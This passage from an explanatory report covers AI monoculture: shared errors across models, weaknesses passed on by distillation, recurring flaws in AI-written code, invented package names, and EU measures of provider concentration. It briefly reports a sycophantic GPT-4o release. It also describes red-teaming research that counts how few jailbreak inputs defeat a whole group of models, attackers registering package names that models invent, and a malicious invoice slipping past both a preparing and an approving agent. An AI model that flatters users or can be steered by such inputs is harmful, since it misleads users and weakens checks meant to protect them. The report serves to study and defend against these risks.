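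Voting can also fail because two poor models can outvote a good one. Across all groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate on hard questions than the group's best member. Among models of similar accuracy, however, combining answers from different models beat combining repeated answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

Models may fail together because their developers train them on much of the same text, or because one model learned from another's output (distillation). In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyze mathematically how gaps in shared data affect the models trained on it. For example, suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, and several developers train on the same random sample of 1,000 people. The chance that the sample includes nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,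 or about 37%, in which case none of the models can learn anything about its members.

Training more models on that sample would not help, because retraining on the same data reduces only the mistakes that come from random choices made during training. A sample five times as large would cut the chance of a gap to less than 1%. The theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, not chatbots, but it explains why ten models trained on data from one source can share a blind spot.

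### Errors that do not average out

Some systems combine the actions of many models without anyone planning it. If thousands of investors let AI models trade for them, the share price reflects the average of what the models do. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied how much of the models' individual quirks would remain in that average.

The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios each. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, as well as recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. A trader should normally buy if the price is $100 and the true value is $120. The researchers estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to this gap, then studied the deviation, which is the part of each trade that the gap did not explain.

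Suppose *N* agents trade, each agent's deviation has variance σ², and any two deviations have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *N* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²) ÷ *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ²

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero because independent deviations cancel. The second term, ρσ², does not contain *N*, so adding agents never reduces it.

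Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. According to the formula, the benefit of adding models shrinks quickly at that correlation.

| Agents | Variance if deviations were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 7 | 0.0030 | 0.0116 |
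| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

However many agents take part, their average is no steadier than the average of about two independent agents. By the same reasoning, a group of *N* models with an average pairwise correlation of ρ is equivalent to *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent models. By this measure, the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested are equivalent to 1.4 independent models, and a group of ten based on smaller models is equivalent to 3.5.

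A deviation includes any response to price trends or analysts' opinions, and some of those responses may be sensible. The floor of 0.010 therefore measures how far the models act alike for reasons other than the price gap, which is not exactly how far they make the same mistakes.

Ross and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general ability tests had more strongly correlated deviations, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues, however, found that sharing a company predicted agreement on both leaderboards.

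The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ross and colleagues' paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are far too few to rule out an effect of the size that Kim and colleagues found among tens of thousands of pairs. Chen also found slightly higher correlations within a model family than between families (0.53 against 0.46 on one set of questions). Switching to another company's model probably reduces shared mistakes a little, but less than one would expect from the number of competing brands.

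### The same false news in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues also tested how similar behaviour affects a market. They simulated trading in one share whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one AI model that received a signal of the share's value. The researchers measured the average gap between the price and the true value.

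When the AI traders had accurate information, their similarity helped because they bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high. The price error fell steadily as they replaced the random traders. In markets with only AI traders, the average error ranged from 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded more cautiously.

The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments a round, all falsely claiming that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. The price error now grew with the share of AI traders. When they made up the whole market, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of random traders. Every AI order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did, less than the 50% expected by chance.

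The simulation covered only one stock, and the researchers ran each misinformation condition only three times. They used smaller or mid-range models rather than the strongest available. The false comments also told the traders to act on the lower value, so the result partly reflects how readily the models follow instructions. No human traders were given the same comments for comparison.

Each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mix of providers would have protected the price. A mix may not have helped much, because every model would have read the same false comments. Companies that use different models but subscribe to the same news feed can still fail for the same reason.

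### Objections from the study of hiring

Researchers call it a monoculture when most users depend on the same or very similar systems. Much of the debate concerns hiring, where critics fear that if all employers use one algorithm, they will all turn away the same applicants.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés, with each employer interviewing the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest for the same job. If 20 employers use one model, they all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. When the employers used different models, about 20% of applicants got none. If each employer had chosen independently and at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants rejected everywhere, but left it far higher than independent choices would have. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable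 for the job.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that getting a job matters more than getting an interview. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though different algorithms may exclude different people. An employer that loses its first choice hires the next person on the list, so an applicant rejected by one employer can still be hired by another.

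In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, employers' use of a single model helped successful applicants, who received more offers and could choose the job they liked best. Employers did worse because they missed more of the strongest candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan also reject the objection that monoculture takes away people's power to improve their chances. They argue that a good algorithm would respond to new skills and qualifications, and that having many algorithms rewards people who send out more applications, who tend to be wealthier.

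Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Several independent algorithms together contain more information than one does, and if all employers follow the same algorithm, they may never learn that it has underrated someone. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers with separate algorithms hired better people than employers who shared one equally good algorithm. But employers hired the best people when they shared a single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining algorithms this way may be impractical, and that real algorithms would not be independent.

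Hedden and Raghavan's defence against the exclusion objection depends on jobs being limited and exclusive, so it does not carry over to failures of shared models. Wrong answers are not limited, so a model that misstates a drug's dose can do so for every hospital that asks, and one hospital receiving the mistake does not make another safer. Hedden and Raghavan draw a similar distinction themselves, accepting that identical rankings would exclude more people from film prizes because every jury can give its prize to the same actor.

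The informational objection applies here too, though correlated errors make a second model less valuable than in the simulations. The answer to that objection also applies, because combining models can reduce ordinary mistakes. But if every hospital used the same combined system, an outage or a stolen password could affect them all. LiteLLM's users had the same problem in March 2026, when one package held their keys to several providers.

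Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bias is easier to detect and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. The same is true of other faults, because the provider of a shared model can fix a fault for everyone at once, while separate models may each need their own investigation.

### Whether people pick up the models' errors

Errors could spread further if people who consult models begin to think like them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

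Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Some of that correlation comes from how Spiro defines an error, as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who knew nothing about the events and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because on each event, both would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

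To see whether people had picked up the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts normally do when news comes in. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that people had closed 2.3% of the gap between their forecasts and the models', with a margin of error from −2.7% to 7.3%.

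The study found no clear sign that errors had passed from models to people, but it could easily have missed such an effect. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The later forecasts were also made in February 2023 or soon after, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and none of the three models in the study existed yet.

The influence may have run from people to models. Before ChatGPT was released, people on Metaculus had overestimated the chance of events in technology by an average of 25.0 percentage points, and the models overestimated it by 24.9. Human and AI biases had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics, which are too few for a firm conclusion, but the models probably learned these biases from what people had written. Someone who asks a model to check a hunch may therefore get the same bias back, stated more confidently.

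Metaculus users are also a poor guide to everyone else. As a group, they forecast much more accurately than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract has more reason to accept the answer.

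## How one model's weakness is copied into other models and programs

When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, the fault ended for everyone using it. Some weaknesses last longer because people have already copied them elsewhere. Developers can copy a weakness into another model by training that model on the original's answers (distillation), and programmers can copy one into their own software by using code that a model wrote.

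### The security argument against identical software

Security researchers worried about copied weaknesses long before chatbots. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. An attacker who finds a flaw in one copy of a program can use it against every other copy. One flaw in an operating system that runs on 90% of computers can expose all of those computers. If they were split evenly among ten systems, the attacker would need ten different flaws to reach as many.

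The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thinks Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply it to computers, at a 1997 workshop in Boston.

Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake after the 2003 report, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Three years later, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist viruses and worms. The scrambling gives a single supplier's customers some diversity by arranging the same program differently in each computer's memory, so an attack built for one machine often fails on another. Copies of an AI model don't normally differ like this, so an input that defeats one copy will usually defeat the rest.

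Using models from several companies helps only if those models have different weaknesses. But they tend to give the same wrong answers, and distillation may also leave them open to the same attacks.

### One teacher, many students

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer collects its answers, often with its written reasoning, and trains a second model (the student) to produce similar text. The student can inherit the teacher's weaknesses as well as its skills.

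*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how widely a teacher model's answers can spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama, two families of open-weight models from other companies. Other people have trained models from five developers on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. A customer choosing among these student models would see several brands and might not notice that they share a teacher.

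Reading the teacher's answers before training on them may not keep a weakness out of the new model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite earlier research in which distillation passed on traits that were not visible in the training data.

### Counting the inputs that defeat a whole group

Developers usually test how easily an attacker can make one model give a harmful answer that it should refuse. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues asked how many different inputs an attacker would need to do this to every model in a group.

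They start from one harmful request and allow certain changes to it. For each changed input *x′*, C(*x′*) is the set of models it defeats. In a group of *M* models, the attacker wants to defeat at least a share 1 − δ, where δ is the share that may escape. If *V* is a collection of inputs and |*V*| is the number of inputs in it, the measure is:

shared-weakness score = (smallest |*V*| for which the sets C(*x′*) together contain at least (1 − δ) × *M* models) ÷ *M*

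The researchers call this measure systemic adversarial robustness. A low score means that a few inputs are enough to reach the required share, so the models have weaknesses in common. If no set of inputs reaches that share, the score is 1.

The table shows which of four invented models, A, B, C and D, fail on each of four possible inputs in two cases.

| Input | Separate weaknesses | Shared weakness |
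|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B and C |
| 2 | B | none |
| 3 | C | none |
| 4 | D | D |
| Inputs needed to defeat all four | 4 | 2 |
| Score for all four (δ = 0) | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Score for three of the four (δ = 0.25) | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

In both cases, each model fails on exactly one of the four inputs. Testing the models one at a time would therefore give the same results, even though the attacker's job is twice as easy in the second case.

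Nobody can list every possible input to a real model, so the researchers search for one input that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and search again for the rest. This can use more inputs than necessary. For example, if one input defeats A, B and C, and another defeats D, E and F, two are enough. But if the first search finds an input that defeats A, B, D and E, the attacker may need separate inputs for C and F, for a total of three. The search can also miss an input altogether. Both errors make a group of models look safer than it is.

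### Results after training on shared teachers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. After all 20 had trained on labels from the same teacher model, it took fewer inputs to fool 85% of them, although each program alone was about as hard to fool as before.

They then trained two groups of language models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and afterwards on answers from Claude Opus. The six-model group had five versions of Qwen and one of Llama, and the eight-model group had models from five developers. The figures are the number of inputs needed to defeat every model in the group, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

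| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 | −47% |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 | −29% |

Most of the fall came after the second teacher in the six-model group but after the first in the eight-model group, so neither teacher was consistently worse. To succeed against half of the eight models, an attacker needed only about two inputs even before the training, and about 1.4 after it.

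Sharing a teacher is a plausible cause of the fall, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals in general, and a group of weaker models takes fewer inputs to defeat even if their weaknesses are unrelated. In a separate test on ten small models, the shared-weakness score (with up to 15% of the models allowed to escape) fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that the group lost more than its members did, but the two percentages measure different things, so the gap is only suggestive. Comparing against a group of models that each had a different teacher would be a much better test.

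The six models are an especially difficult case because they started with no safety training. Some may have failed to give harmful answers at first because they were bad at following requests, and training on a good teacher would also have made them better at that.

An automatic classifier labelled answers as harmful or not, and it will have made some mistakes. The models were all open and mostly small (the largest Qwen version had 32 billion parameters), so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the biggest hosted models. The paper is inconsistent about whether the second teacher was Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6.

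If the effect is real, it matters most where one model is supposed to check another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for AI agents that fail on the same input because they run on similar models. For example, a company might have one agent prepare payments and another approve them. If both agents' models were trained from the same teacher model, a single malicious invoice might get past both.

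### The same flaw in unrelated programs

Programmers spread flaws by copying each other's code well before AI. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) studied one such flaw across projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They warn that when a flaw repeats in many projects, an attacker who finds it once can easily attack the others.

A coding model can put the same weakness into many programs even if their developers never copy from one another. If thousands of people ask it for a login page, many will get similar code. If that code has a security flaw, a bakery's online shop and a clinic's booking site could both have it.

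In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring security flaws in 1,050 programs written by six coding models. Most were web applications: shops, blogs, social networks, dashboards and internal company tools. The researchers used two automatic scanners to find flaws and scored how often those tied to a particular feature, such as file upload, recurred.

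| Where the flaw came back | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The same task in different words | 12% (Grok) | 36% (Composer) |
| Another application of the same kind | 28% (Grok) | 46% (Composer) |
| An application of a different kind | 42% (GPT-5.2) | 59% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that many of the flaws come from the model's coding habits rather than from a particular task. There is good evidence that flaws recur. Using the flaws a model had produced before, the researchers correctly predicted at least one flaw in 69% of its new programs, according to one scanner. The same number of random guesses succeeded in only 10%.

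The order of the scores is harder to accept, because a flaw should be more likely to return when the same task is reworded than in a different kind of application, and the table shows the opposite. The scores probably count repeats on different bases, so comparing rows may mean little. The scanners also raise false alarms. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's were real insecure patterns.

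Switching to another company's model may not avoid the same flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation programs, including one that sends email and one that watches a folder for new files. All three produced the same types of flaw in the same places, and only three flaws were unique to one model. For example, every folder-watching program could be made to use files outside the folder it was meant to watch.

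Kordonsky and colleagues found larger differences between models. A model's record was less useful for predicting another model's flaws than for predicting its own. Both results can be true if models make the same broad types of mistake but differ in which ones they make most often.

Newer models write somewhat safer code. The security company Veracode tested 18 models on four types of flaw and found a flaw in 38% of cases, down from 44% in its previous test, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. The best two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, still failed 27% of the time. Most of the improvement came from one type of flaw that is easy to fix by matching patterns, and models made little progress on flaws that require following data through several parts of a program. Veracode sells code scanning, so it benefits from alarm about AI-written code,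 though here it reported an improvement.

### Packages that do not exist

Models also sometimes generate instructions to install a package that does not exist. An attacker can register that package's name on a public registry, and the next programmer who follows the same instructions will install whatever the attacker put there. Anybody with an email address can register an unused name, whereas the people who corrupted LiteLLM first had to steal its publishing passwords.

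Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this happens. They gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. One set came from questions on the site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected the package names in the install commands, asked each model which packages the task and the code required, and checked every name against the public registries.

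AI models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The share of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

A name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker. To see how often invented names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never again in 39%. Many invented names therefore recur reliably, and an attacker could find them by asking the model the same questions as other users.

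People do install such packages. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. As with LiteLLM, the number of people behind those downloads is unknown.

### Invented names in 2026

Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Spracklen and colleagues' prompts. Much smaller models still do far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

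| Models | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|
| Commercial models in the 2024 study | 5.2% |
| Open models in the 2024 study | 21.7% |
| Churilov's five models, April 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Eight models including very small ones, 2026, Python only | 24.7% |

None of the five models Churilov tested had a lower rate than the 3.6% measured for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. The comparison is rough, because Churilov counted only names in the code and install commands and did not ask the models for lists. DeepSeek's open-weight model, at 4.8%, now has a rate similar to those of the commercial models.

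These rates also depend on the question. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request in which a hurried user named a package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models went along with it. In another case, the model with the lowest error rate in the study attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gave the user a reason to trust the package.

All five models in Churilov's data invented the same 104 package names. More than half of these are one character away from the name of a real package, so a programmer could easily miss the error. The 104 names are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 42% of the times a model gave an invented name (2,699 of 6,363). A count of different names gives a rare slip the same weight as a mistake that every model makes repeatedly. The 2024 finding that 81% of different invented names came from only one model each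 can therefore make the problem seem less widely shared than it is.

Actual attacks seem to be uncommon so far. About 1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282) had been registered within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malicious software, and another was an empty package published to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect most of the others. Models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

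Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, which made it possible to check whether publishing names attracts attackers. The published names were no more likely to be registered than the unpublished ones, but the groups were so small that only a large increase would have been detectable.

### Correcting the source and correcting the copies

A provider can correct a hosted model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Once people have copied a weakness from the model into other models or programs, someone has to repair each copy separately, as with the computers in the CrowdStrike outage. The copies are harder to find than those computers because no crash reveals them.

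Correcting a model keeps its flaw out of new programs but does not repair the programs that already have it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model puts the same flaw into 1,000 new programs a week and its provider corrects the model after 20 weeks. By then, 20,000 programs have the flaw. If owners repair a tenth of the remaining flawed programs each month, about 5,600 still have it a year later.

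Programs that contain a model's flawed code are hard to find because generated code isn't labeled. When attackers corrupted LiteLLM, FutureSearch could list the packages that depended on it. Nobody can make such a list for a login page that a model wrote and a programmer pasted into a private project.

Similarly, correcting a teacher model does not correct the student models distilled from it. Each student's developer has to learn of the weakness and retrain the model, and everyone who downloaded the old version has to replace it. A developer who kept the teacher's old answers could even train the weakness into a new model after the teacher was corrected.

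Retraining can also do damage. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two open models on answers from which they had removed the invented names.

| Model | Invented names before | After | Programming tasks solved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 16.4% |

DeepSeek Coder almost stopped inventing packages but solved only half as many programming tasks. A less drastic method is to look up real packages and add them to the prompt before the model answers. This cut the rate at which CodeLlama invented packages to 13.4%, and it more than halved the average rate for the eight models in the 2026 test, to 11.5%. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so people who run their own copy can add it without waiting for the developer.

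Central correction also fails when several providers' models share the weakness. Churilov suggests that models invent the same package names because they learned from the same tutorials and naming conventions, so retraining at one company would leave the others' users exposed. Package registries are better placed to act, because blocking the 104 shared names would deal with 42% of the mentions of invented names in his data, whichever model a programmer used. PyPI's rules already prevented anyone from registering most of the Python names on an earlier version of the list.

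Finished programs have no equivalent of a registry, and AI cannot yet reliably repair them one by one. Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 repairs for six known flaws, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror*. Only 26% fully solved the problem, and about half left attackers at least one way in. The success rate rose to 65% with correct guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance.

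Repetition helps defenders, because when the same flaw is in thousands of programs, one expert's good description of it can help many owners find and repair their own copies. Kordonsky and colleagues recommend that providers also test for known flaws whenever a model writes a sensitive feature such as a login or payment page. Both measures depend on somebody recognising the flaw first, and on the owners of old programs checking them.

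## How regulators and insurers measure dependence on a few providers

The usual measures of dependence on AI providers disagree, and each leaves out something important. This dependence should still be easier to measure than the spread of a model's flawed code, because a handful of companies run the most widely used models, while nobody has a list of all the programs that contain the code.

### Shares of users and spending

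A provider's share of users shows roughly how many people its worst outage could affect. But the measure gives someone who asks for a recipe once a month the same weight as a clinic that dictates every patient's notes, and it leaves out people who use the model through another company's software.

Measuring dependence by share of business spending gives heavy users more weight. By this measure, Anthropic looks larger than its number of users suggests, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. But a model that costs twice as much for the same work counts double. An open-weight model that a thousand companies run on their own computers may not count. A company that pays GitHub for Copilot may depend on Claude without paying Anthropic. The best-known estimates of providers' shares come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so they are a poor basis for comparing Anthropic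 with its rivals.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and ten equal companies score 1,000 (10 × 10²). American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Here is the index for four chatbots, using the latest public user figures.

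| Service | Users | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,200 million | 46.8% | 2,194 |
| Gemini app | 1,000 million | 39.0% | 1,523 |
| Claude | 245 million | 9.6% | 91 |
| Grok features | 117 million | 4.6% | 21 |
| Total | 2,562 million | 100% | about 3,830 |

The result is rough because the user counts aren't directly comparable and leave out every other chatbot. If many small services had another 500 million users between them, the index would fall to about 2,680, still well above 1,800.

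Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, in this case 2.6. The index also has a useful meaning for outages. Suppose each service has the same probability *q* of failing completely on a given day, and *s* is its share of users, written as a fraction:

average share of users affected = *q* × (sum of *s*) = *q*

average of the squared shares affected = *q* × (sum of *s*²) = *q* × index ÷ 10,000

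Concentration doesn't change the first result, the average number of people affected. The second rises with the index because the same total comes in fewer, larger outages. The example of dividing CrowdStrike's customers among ten suppliers followed the same pattern.

### Shared computing sites

The index counts each company separately, even if two of them depend on the same computers. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity from Google. If a fault at Google stopped both Claude and Gemini, they would in effect be one service with 48.6% of users. Counting them that way would raise the index from 3,830 to about 4,580. Counting Claude and Grok as one service, because of the Memphis lease, would raise it only to about 3,920.

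Both adjustments are upper limits, because Claude also runs elsewhere. The effect of losing a site depends on how much spare capacity the others have. Suppose a provider has 40% of its computers at one site and normally uses 70% of its total capacity. Losing the site leaves 60%, so about one request in seven fails. If the provider normally used half its capacity, it could lose the site without rejecting any requests. Contracts disclose megawatts and prices, but regulators would also need to know how busy the computers are and how quickly work can move to other sites.

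### The International AI Safety Report on single points of failure

Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave guidance on the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which warns that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. A few models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which together affect billions of users. A fault in one model can therefore spread to every application that depends on it, in several sectors at once. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways.

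The argument is sound, but the cited evidence is mostly indirect. For the models' reach, Bengio and colleagues cite a Partnership on AI publication on documenting the models' impacts. For the spread of faults, they cite three works on algorithms that treat the same people badly everywhere: a philosophical argument by Creel and Hellman, a mathematical model of hiring by Kleinberg and Raghavan, and a study by Bommasani and colleagues of whether systems with shared components fail the same people. A taxonomy of systemic risks supports the point about several sectors. The last two sources cited cover similarities in how models represent information internally, rather than whether models fail together.

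The same report estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, so "billions of users" presumably includes people exposed only indirectly, such as patients whose doctor uses one.

Events since the report was published in February 2026 support parts of the claim. The LiteLLM compromise showed that one package could expose keys to many providers, and the September outages showed that competing chatbots can fail together. But the LiteLLM compromise was a failure of connecting software, and problems with computing sites and routing probably caused the outages. There is still no well-documented case of a fault in one model causing serious harm in several sectors.

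Such a case would also be hard to document, according to Bengio and colleagues, because neither developers nor regulators can easily find out everything a model is used for. That makes the model harder to test thoroughly before release, and correcting it afterwards can disrupt the businesses that depend on it.

### The AI Act's test for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society, and be able to spread through products that use the models.

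The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the test, as it stood on 27 July 2026, for classifying a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

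A common rule of thumb for language models estimates training computation from the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the number of tokens in the training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | no |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | no |
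| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | yes |

This calculation does not include reach, so the presumption would apply to the largest model even if nobody used it, and not to the smallest one running on a billion phones. Hacker and colleagues object that the threshold may miss small systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large ones that few people depend on. They also see no reason to limit systemic risk to the most advanced models, since discrimination or false answers from an ordinary model can also cause widespread harm.

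The threshold is practical because a provider can calculate a model's training computation before release, whereas nobody knows the model's reach until people start using it. It makes sense as an early filter for dangerous capabilities, but not as a measure of dependence.

The AI Act's threshold is also becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended much of the Act in July, did not change the threshold. The Commission can still change it without a new law, but Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object before a change takes effect.

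The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules for their providers since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### 10,000 business users

When the Commission itself decides whether to designate a model, Annex XIII of the Act requires it to consider the model's reach, along with its size, training data, training computation, types of input and output, test results and number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It sets no equivalent number for end users.

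Passing the 10,000 threshold does not automatically classify a model as having systemic risk, because reach is only one of the criteria. The threshold is low for a leading provider. Anthropic has more than 10,000 large customers worldwide, and many smaller ones.

Counting business users could still miss a model that many people depend on. If 50 banks with a million customers each used the same model to detect fraud, a fault could expose 50 million people, but the provider would have only 50 business users. A model that ten thousand small shops use to write product descriptions would meet the criterion with far less at stake. An open-weight model may have no registered users.

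The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an outside study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), but the July 2026 amendments left Annex XIII unchanged.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) measures reach more directly. It imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

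On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March (Creatives Unite, *Commission*, 2026), about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

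The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions. A chatbot that relied only on its training might therefore not be designated, however many people used it. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with designation.

Other chatbots may be large enough for designation. The Gemini app would reach 45 million EU users if 4.5% of its billion monthly users were in the EU, and Claude would if about 18% of its estimated 245 million were. Designation also depends on whether the Commission considers each one a search engine or a platform.

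| EU test | What it measures | Threshold | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, presumption | computation used in training | 10²⁵ operations | small models with many users |
| AI Act, reach criterion | registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | the number of people behind each business |
| DSA | average monthly users in the EU | 45 million | people who reach a model through other companies' products |

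Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They are right about reach, because the DSA at least counts people, but it counts the users of a service rather than of a model. A provider that sold its model only through an API could serve every large bank in Europe without having 45 million users of its own.

The DSA's duties also have little to do with dependence. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to minors, health, elections, fundamental rights and public security. Those duties could cover a sycophantic update like the one in April 2025, but they are poorly suited to dealing with a two-hour outage or checking whether a hospital has a fallback. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) expects many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission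 begins supervising the service.

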